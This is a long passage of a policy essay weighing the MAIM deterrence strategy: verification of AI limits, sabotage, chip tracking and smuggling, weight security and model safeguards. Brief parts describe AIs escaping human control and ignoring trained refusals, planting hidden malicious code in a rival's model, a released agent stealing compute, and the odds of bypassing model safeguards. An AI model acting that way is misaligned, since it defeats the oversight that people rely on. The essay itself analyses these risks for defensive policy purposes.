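| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether a site's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Limits on data flow between chips | That a site cannot easily join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology | Training methods that need less communication |
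| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | One version needs up to two years of development | Breaking the protection against tampering |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything that employees know | Available, with strong precedents | Fear, or keeping employees in the dark |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, because few companies can make them and hidden sites may be hard to find. The two views fit different circumstances. Satellites would work best before deterrence changes developers' behaviour, because developers who face no limits have strong reasons to build a few enormous sites that are easy to photograph. Once a limit or a threat of attack exists, a developer trying to avoid detection would spread the work over many smaller sites. Scher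 and Thiergart warn that inspectors might then have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips.

A state can know where the chips are without knowing what they are doing. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons. In the following week, the affected research used 59 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. Total use hardly changed, so an observer measuring the electricity supply would probably have noticed nothing.

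Inspectors could instead ask a data centre to account for its chips' time. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of that time, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough to run 10,000 chips for 15 days. The site therefore passes only if a forbidden project would need more than that. To check the records, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work elsewhere and compare the results, but both governments would have to trust the facility where inspectors repeated the work.

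Location reports rely on how long a chip takes to answer signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The same check could help to catch smuggled chips, but it would not show what a chip was being used for.

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by limiting data flow between chips. They could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text between users and a chatbot, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising, partly because inspectors would not need to see anyone's code.

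The limit on connection speed is poorly suited to enforcing the proposed red line, though. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on detecting large training runs, whereas the AIs in a recursion would spend much of their time reasoning and writing code, which is inference that the slow connection is designed to allow. The limit would obstruct a recursion mainly when the AIs tried to train a large successor. To catch the recursion earlier, inspectors would have to monitor all the inference in a country. Scher and Thiergart consider that difficult because a single unmonitored copy of the model could be doing the forbidden work.

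They also suggest training AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible with a few years' effort for systems like those of 2024, but might be extremely hard for much more capable ones. This training would be least dependable in the case that matters most here, because an AI that has escaped human control may ignore it too.

Better technology may ease some of these problems. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that newer research on verification was early but promising. Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But most of the methods they examined still needed years of research. The secure processors are among the more advanced ideas. Engineers might design and test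 one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. If the design and testing began in December 2026 and took nearly two years, they would finish in late 2028, more than six months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

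## Would the threat of sabotage hold, or lead to war?

The threat of sabotage may fail even if a government's spies have found a rival's recursion and are sure of what they have seen. According to a checklist by MIRI's David Abecassis, the threat needs a clear and visible red line, and the state making it must be able and willing to carry it out. The harm to the rival must also outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be a government that weighs harm against gain at all.

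### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that any method would do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore the last good copy. Malware that destroys hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips run by different companies, and staff could cut the power once they saw it spreading. He estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. If an attack destroyed the same share of chips at the start of a 90-day training run, and the remaining chips took over the work, the run would finish about 11 days late.

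Missiles destroy more, but they would have to hit many targets. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's critique of MAIM, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

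A state may not need to hit hundreds of targets to stop one recursion, because only the sites able to run it matter. Delaney thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to destroy. He also describes a subtler attack, in which China plants hidden malicious code in an American model, or claims to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work. This could prevent domination, but it is a dangerous way to prevent a loss of control, because the code could make the model harder to control if its owner kept using it for research.

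In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, posted beneath it, a defender of MAIM counts stealing model weights as sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Again, theft helps only against domination, because either country could then lose control of the model.

The best evidence that sabotage only delays AI comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in a crisis. Abecassis reports that in two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend heavily on what the organisers already believe about sabotage.

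### Data centres under attack in 2026

Iran attacked data centres before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The attacks knocked the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

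The damage lasted for months. In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that by September the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and Amazon could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that Amazon was still making repairs and gave no date for finishing them. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that data centres are vulnerable, since a middling military power put buildings owned by one of the world's richest companies out of use for half a year.

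But Amazon had advised customers to move their work to other regions, and those who did could carry on. An AI developer with spare chips and a backup of its model weights could do the same. Iran also wasn't trying to stop an AI project. RUSI suggests it wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, test whether the sites supported enemy forces, and disrupt daily life. Iran was already at war, so its attacks are weak evidence of whether a country at peace would bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

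The United Arab Emirates seems likely to replace most of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering underground halls, mountain shelters for the most sensitive data, missile interceptors and blast-resistant concrete. They began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing on its neighbours. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, and showed a map of its supposed location. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is progressing as planned.

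This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on states leaving their data centres exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja thought data centres would be hard to put underground because of their heat and size. Doing so may well be slow and expensive, but a government that has seen missiles land nearby is willing to consider it, and the threat has not reduced the Emirates' desire for AI.

### Would a state dare?

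A state might be able to sabotage a rival's project but be too afraid to do it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning as evidence that a vague threat can deter. If they are right, such warnings should also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. They could answer that a hacked training run is much less serious than a blackout. But the mild sabotage that a state would dare to attempt is also the easiest for developers to recover from.

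Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments understand the stakes well enough to act. Most people see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it, and that analysts in both countries know the arguments about superintelligence. They expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a persuasive argument that states would prepare attacks, but a head of government would have to order one, and would first need to be convinced that stopping an American company's research was worth risking war.

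Timing makes that decision harder. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. The rival would therefore have to strike early, when the evidence was weakest. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Small risks of error add up in such a standoff. If each of two governments had a 3 per cent chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years would be about 26 per cent.

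Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers, like poor visibility, on the race itself. They also reject RAND's description of the sabotage threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. Their reply depends on the prediction that states would turn to sabotage anyway. Mazarr sees little sign of this, since American officials assume they are ahead and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. If he is right, a doctrine of sabotage would add a danger that neither government has created so far.

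Another RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Burdette and Demelash, examines the variables that could tempt a state to go further and start a preventive war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the paper concludes that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter warns that advisers who explain to governments how much AI could change the world may also make leaders more willing to attack. MAIM has the same problem because it depends on leaders believing in superintelligence, and that belief also gives them more reason to strike first.

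Uncertainty about what AGI will be like does not clearly support either side of this argument. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that it could make the pressure to act especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot judge how large or how distant the danger is.

### What earlier preventive attacks achieved

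Between 1960 and 1964 American officials debated whether to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, by force if necessary. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the idea, but Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States then lived with a danger that had seemed intolerable, deterring China as it deterred the Soviet Union, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Believers in MAIM would answer that superintelligence would leave the weaker side with no means of deterrence.

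In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce material for bombs. The raid did not start a wider war, partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran. But Iraq then built a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid, and that the raid turned this into a determined effort. Foreign governments badly underestimated the new programme until inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq might have got a bomb sooner with the reactor, but the attack clearly made its work harder to detect.

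Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the case of Iran. Stuxnet broke roughly a thousand centrifuges, which Iran replaced. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors soon after. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and this time a regional war followed. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), Iran described its July strike on Amazon's Bahrain site as retaliation for American attacks on the construction site of its Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

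The Iranian case therefore supports the claim that a powerful state will use force to stop a technology it fears. It also shows why one attack may not be enough. Each attack gained some time, but the attackers struck again, and the inspectors who might have made another attack unnecessary lost access.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons when the attack was carried out or considered. The nearest precedent involving a nuclear-armed target is from 1969, when a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites during the Soviet Union's border conflict with China. China had a small arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack. MAIM would need the United States and China to threaten each other with sabotage, and both could respond with nuclear weapons.

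### Would the target lose more than it would by stopping?

A rational government gives in to a threat only if defiance would leave it worse off. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or another state sabotages it, so it may as well try.

The objection is strongest if a government must choose between superintelligence and nothing. In the earlier invented example, a government could spend 10 units on a dash for superintelligence worth 100 if it succeeds, or keep 30 from ordinary AI that its rivals would leave alone. Trying means giving up that 30, so a high enough chance of failure should deter it. Sabotage that only causes delay is a much weaker deterrent. Suppose each successful attack costs 10 in repairs and postpones success by a year, which makes success worth 5 less. After expenses, the dash is worth 90 with no attacks, 75 after one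 and 45 after three. The government would have to expect at least four successful attacks before the dash was no better than ordinary AI.

Abecassis concludes that if sabotage cannot guarantee that a rival's AI project fails, the state making the threat will be drawn towards punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Deterrence by denial is usually thought to be more stable than deterrence by punishment, because the threatened response is limited to stopping the act. MAIM would lose that advantage just when the prize was large enough for a rival to defy the threat.

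Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both objections that the threat would be useful even if it only slowed a rival or steered it away from a recursion. This defence is reasonable, but it lowers the standard for success and gives up much of MAIM's appeal, which is that nobody should have to carry out the threat.

### Would the rival weigh the costs?

Leaders need not be perfectly rational for deterrence to work, but they must respond to the prospect of losses. One reason for optimism, according to Abecassis, is that governments often dislike risk. A leader might refuse a gamble with a good average result because it could lose a huge investment or start a war. But fear, ambition, trouble at home or unhappiness with the present balance of power could push the same leader to take the gamble. Abecassis thinks that neither the United States nor China is content to risk falling behind.

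The people whom the threat of sabotage is meant to deter may not be in government. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) notes that private companies are developing the most advanced AI and may have different interests from the state. A company's managers might expect their government to protect them from foreign sabotage or pay for the damage. The government might leave the company alone for fear of hurting the country's chance of winning the AI race.

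Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, also says the rival must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies, a condition missing from Abecassis's checklist. In the tabletop exercises, both sides routinely sabotaged each other. A government that expects attacks on its data centres whatever it does has no reason to hold back from a recursion. MAIM therefore requires saboteurs to leave ordinary AI alone, even though that AI helps a rival's economy and armed forces and they would constantly be tempted to do a little extra damage.

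She distinguishes deterrence, which is meant to preserve the status quo, from compellence, which is meant to make somebody stop what they are already doing. Strategists generally consider compellence harder, since the target must back down in public. If companies start a recursion gradually, by handing over a few more tasks to AI each month, a foreign threat will come when the work is well under way, so its purpose will have to be compellence.

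Lonergan thinks particular uses of military AI may be easier to deter than its development, though a credible threat to power supplies, chips and data centres could have some influence on development too. Deterring use might be enough for a state that fears domination, but it would not help a state that fears loss of control, because an AI could escape during development, before anyone had decided to use it.

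### A one-in-four chance?

Delaney has estimated the probabilities for a case in which the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to end China's time as a great power or bring down its government. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

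The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to yield | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States yields | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

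Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that AI development slows by at least six months. On his definitions, that chance is 42 per cent, because both of the last two rows include the delay. The 17 per cent deserves as much attention as the 25, because it is the chance that one nuclear power attacks another's AI projects and the victim carries on. That outcome need not lead to war, but it is the most likely way for MAIM to cause one.

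The table has no row for the outcome MAIM's supporters want most, in which the threat is so convincing that the United States never races and China never attacks. Delaney recognises this possibility but counts China as acting only if its attacks cause a delay, so his estimate may understate how well the threat could work.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. The product is 12.5 per cent if each of the three chances is 50 per cent, and 73 per cent if each is 90 per cent. Three equal chances would each have to be about 79 per cent for MAIM to be more likely than not, so someone could find every step of the argument probable and still reasonably expect it to fail.

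Delaney calls his premises "largely independent", but also writes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. He can still multiply his figures, because each is conditional on the one before, but the conditional figures are hard to choose. Suppose the United States is equally likely to be in a yielding mood, with a 90 per cent chance of backing down, or a defiant one, with a 30 per cent chance, so that the average is still 60. If China reads the mood correctly, it might attack 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, which also averages 60. The chance that China attacks and the United States yields then rises from 25 to about 32 per cent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States does not yield falls from 17 to about 11.

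China might instead attack mostly when the United States is defiant. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, and a country at war is unlikely to yield. Reversing China's two figures lowers the chance of success to 19 per cent and raises the chance of defiance to 23 per cent. Although the averages are unchanged, the likelier outcome of MAIM shifts from a settlement to a confrontation.

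Whether this gamble is worth taking depends on what success would prevent. If unchecked racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and an American retreat would halve it, then at Delaney's 25 per cent chance of a retreat, MAIM would reduce the risk of losing control by 1.9 percentage points. If one in ten of the defiant cases led to nuclear war, MAIM would add 1.7 points to the risk of nuclear war. Someone who thought losing control much worse than nuclear war would accept the exchange, and someone who thought them equally bad would be close to indifferent. Delaney leaves the choice open, since it also depends on how likely researchers are to make AI safe in the time gained.

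### More careful, or more secretive and hurried?

A threat of sabotage could make developers safer if they believed that rivals would spare a careful project. Otherwise it gives them a reason to rush. Suppose a project needs six months to build a superintelligence and another six for safety tests, and faces a 5 per cent chance of crippling sabotage each month. It has a 54 per cent chance of finishing both, but a 74 per cent chance of finishing if it skips the tests. Now suppose that inspectors can confirm that a project is doing the tests, and that this cuts its monthly risk to 1 per cent for the whole year. The careful project then has an 89 per cent chance of finishing, which is higher than the 74 per cent chance of a project that skips the tests.

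The precedents suggest that the threat of sabotage would lead to secrecy. Iraq hid its nuclear work after Osirak, Iran restricted inspectors after the 2025 bombing, and the Emirates are planning to disperse their data centres. Secrecy itself makes AI projects less safe, because fewer outsiders can find mistakes. Mazarr quotes a summary that ChatGPT wrote for him and endorses its warning that threats of disruption encourage secrecy and arms racing.

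His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress, improve its intelligence gathering, and hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that a surprise attack would be pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar, drawing on the Cold War measures that enabled nuclear forces to survive a first strike. A government confident that its projects would survive has less reason to rush them.

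Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country gains total dominance at a single moment. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 makes this assumption less safe, though it was far from a sudden leap. His plan also does much more for a state that fears domination than for one that fears loss of control. He wants better alignment and control of AI at home, and expects accidents to become more serious. But his plan would protect data centres even when the people running them are reckless, and other states would have promised not to attack them.

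MAIM keeps that check on recklessness but carries a constant risk of war. It would reward careful developers only if saboteurs chose targets by how unsafe the projects were. A government that mainly fears domination would instead target a rival's careful project, because that project is the most likely to succeed.

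## How can dangerous AI be kept from rogue actors?

Deterrence works only on people who weigh losses against gains, and some rogue actors don't. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A threat of retaliation would probably not have stopped them. Their limited expertise did more to hold down the death toll, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could now supply the expertise that such groups lack. They want governments to limit what rogue actors can do, because threats have so little influence on them.

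The same reasoning applies to one way of losing control, in which someone releases a capable agent without safeguards. One person is enough to do this, so the risk depends heavily on how many people hold such an agent. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. With 100 holders, the yearly chance of a release is about 0.1 per cent. With 100,000 holders, it is about 63 per cent, even though the typical holder is no less responsible.

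Hendrycks and colleagues propose three layers of defence to limit how many rogue actors can use dangerous AI. Governments would track AI chips, developers would protect their model weights, and safeguards would stop customers from misusing the models that companies offer to the public.

### Knowing where the chips are

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control advanced AI chips as they do enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that officials can count chips, unlike ideas. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their declared locations and that owners had scrapped those they declared obsolete. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits.

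The United States already licenses many chip exports through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. American officials have resorted to hiding trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

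A chip could instead report its own position. GPS is precise to within about 100 metres, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that faking a GPS signal costs only about $200. The time a chip takes to answer a server in a known place is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore must wait at least 13 milliseconds for a reply from there. A chip that replies in five milliseconds is within 750 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, so using several servers narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

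Timing a chip's replies is better at proving that the chip is outside China than that it is inside, because a reply cannot travel faster than light but can be delayed, either deliberately or by a busy network. IAPS puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but it may not be enough to show that a data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, is outside China.

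IAPS estimates that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared it with physical inspection in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspection never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the system did. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He thinks inspectors would still be useful for following up suspicious readings, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the system would deter.

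Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing. In response to worries about surveillance, the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

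Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more serious objection that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling into China are high but uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed over ten schemes, but the total depends on how much smuggling went undetected. Customs records give some independent support. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion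 of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, identified purchases by universities as another likely route.

It can be hard to establish whether even one company has smuggled chips. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*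 (2026). On 3 December senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive on how many chips had reached China. McGuire (2026) examines the questions he left unanswered in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting them abroad over the internet. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But renting chips from an owner based outside China was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

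A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to chips to get around restrictions on physical shipments, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those going to American-owned buyers.

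The United States allows some advanced chips into China. A January 2026 rule requires the importer to vet its customers and keep blacklisted users from accessing the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues want, which is to keep chips with legitimate users rather than deprive every rival of them.

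Most of this evidence concerns China, a rival state rather than a rogue actor. In one case closer to the strategy's purpose, smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to a Bloomberg report cited by AI Frontiers. None of the cases involves terrorists, who would need far fewer chips. Someone who already has the weights of a large model may be able to run it on one or two eight-chip servers, far below the 760-chip threshold. Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping a rogue actor from training a dangerous model or running thousands of copies than at stopping it from running a single copy. They would do little to stop a released agent that stole computing time from legitimate data centres, because every chip it used would still be in its recorded location.

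### Protecting the weights

A rogue actor who cannot train a dangerous model may try to steal one. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to give employees access to model weights only if their work requires it. Governments would help vet applicants, require tests in which friendly hackers try to break in, and share intelligence about attackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend simple precautions, such as closing the blinds during internal presentations.

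Part of the danger comes from inside AI companies. A researcher visiting family abroad might face pressure from officials there to reveal secrets, and some employees might publish model weights because they believe in open access to technology. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about people who think AI itself should be free. Few of them would steal anything, but one who did would be especially dangerous, because they would be stealing the AI in order to release it.

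The strategy aims to stop terrorists and insiders from stealing model weights, but not the most capable states, partly because the secrecy needed to stop those states would drive away foreign researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that securing weights against the most capable states could take years of extreme effort. Leaving weights open to theft by a superpower also suits mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because a state that steals its rival's weights narrows the rival's lead.

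However, developers probably cannot leave weights open to theft by superpowers and still keep them from everyone else. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. The NSA is one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies and could not keep its own tools from North Korea, so a government that stole an American model might not keep it secure either.

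Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to let individuals carry out cyberattacks that once required a government. If they are right, the security needed to stop terrorists will eventually approach the standard they call implausible. MAIM makes the problem worse because rivals most need to be able to reach the same models that terrorists must never get. Inspections would help, since a government that could inspect a rival's project would have less reason to steal from it.

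American export law no longer has a separate category for AI model weights. The Biden administration created one for certain weights in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule containing that category, and a rule of 19 November 2026 removed it.

Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

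Distillation means training a copy of a model on the model's answers. Better security for the weights would not stop it, because the copier gets the answers through the same service that paying customers use. To stop it, a developer has to notice that a group of accounts is collecting training data and cut them off. The company that makes the copy also decides which safeguards it will have.

### Safeguards on models in use

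Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to check users' requests and the model's answers. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems with these safeguards withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded.

That record is good but not sufficient. If each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, someone who automates 20,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after 100 attempts, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. Checking customers' identities matters because a banned user could otherwise open another account immediately. It also lets a company give more access to people with a good reason for it, such as virologists who study dangerous pathogens.

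Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government tests of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. They would not require a licence to develop AI, since good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. They would instead have the law presume that developers were partly responsible if somebody used their AI to cause great harm. This would give a company good reason to improve its safeguards, provided it could pay for the damage and investigators could trace the harm to its model.

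Most of these defences depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters, identity checks or account bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

### When the weights are public

One safeguard that can partly survive publication of a model's weights is to leave material about cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens out of the training data, so that users can get less of it from the model. But much of hacking is ordinary software skill, which a useful model needs anyway, and anyone with the weights could train the model on the missing material.

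Weak chip controls can also add to the supply of open models. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the weights of models in its Kimi series. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which acquired them through a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, smuggled chips may be helping to produce models that any rogue actor can download. The remote-access rule might reduce this supply by slowing the Chinese developers who publish such models. A measure aimed at a rival state could therefore also delay terrorists who never buy chips.

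Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They wrote in March 2025 that some leading systems already outperformed experts on numerous virology tests. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the strongest closed models by only some months, so open models have probably reached that level since, at least on the tests, and nobody can withdraw them. A ban could still cover more capable models. The suggested precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, is not very reassuring, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

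Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders. A hospital or a volunteer software project can use an open model to look for flaws in its own systems without sending confidential code to a foreign company or waiting for approval. Outside researchers can study how the model works and where its safeguards fail. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that governments should let a technology spread if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. Companies could also vet customers for powerful closed models, which would give trusted defenders access while keeping most attackers out.

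That is a good answer for large companies and established laboratories, but less so for small organisations that a vendor has no time to vet, or for those in countries that an American company does not serve. The availability of Chinese models also weakens the case for banning American companies from publishing theirs, because attackers could download a capable Chinese model instead. A ban would make a difference only for models better than anything already public.

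### Is an AI chip like uranium?

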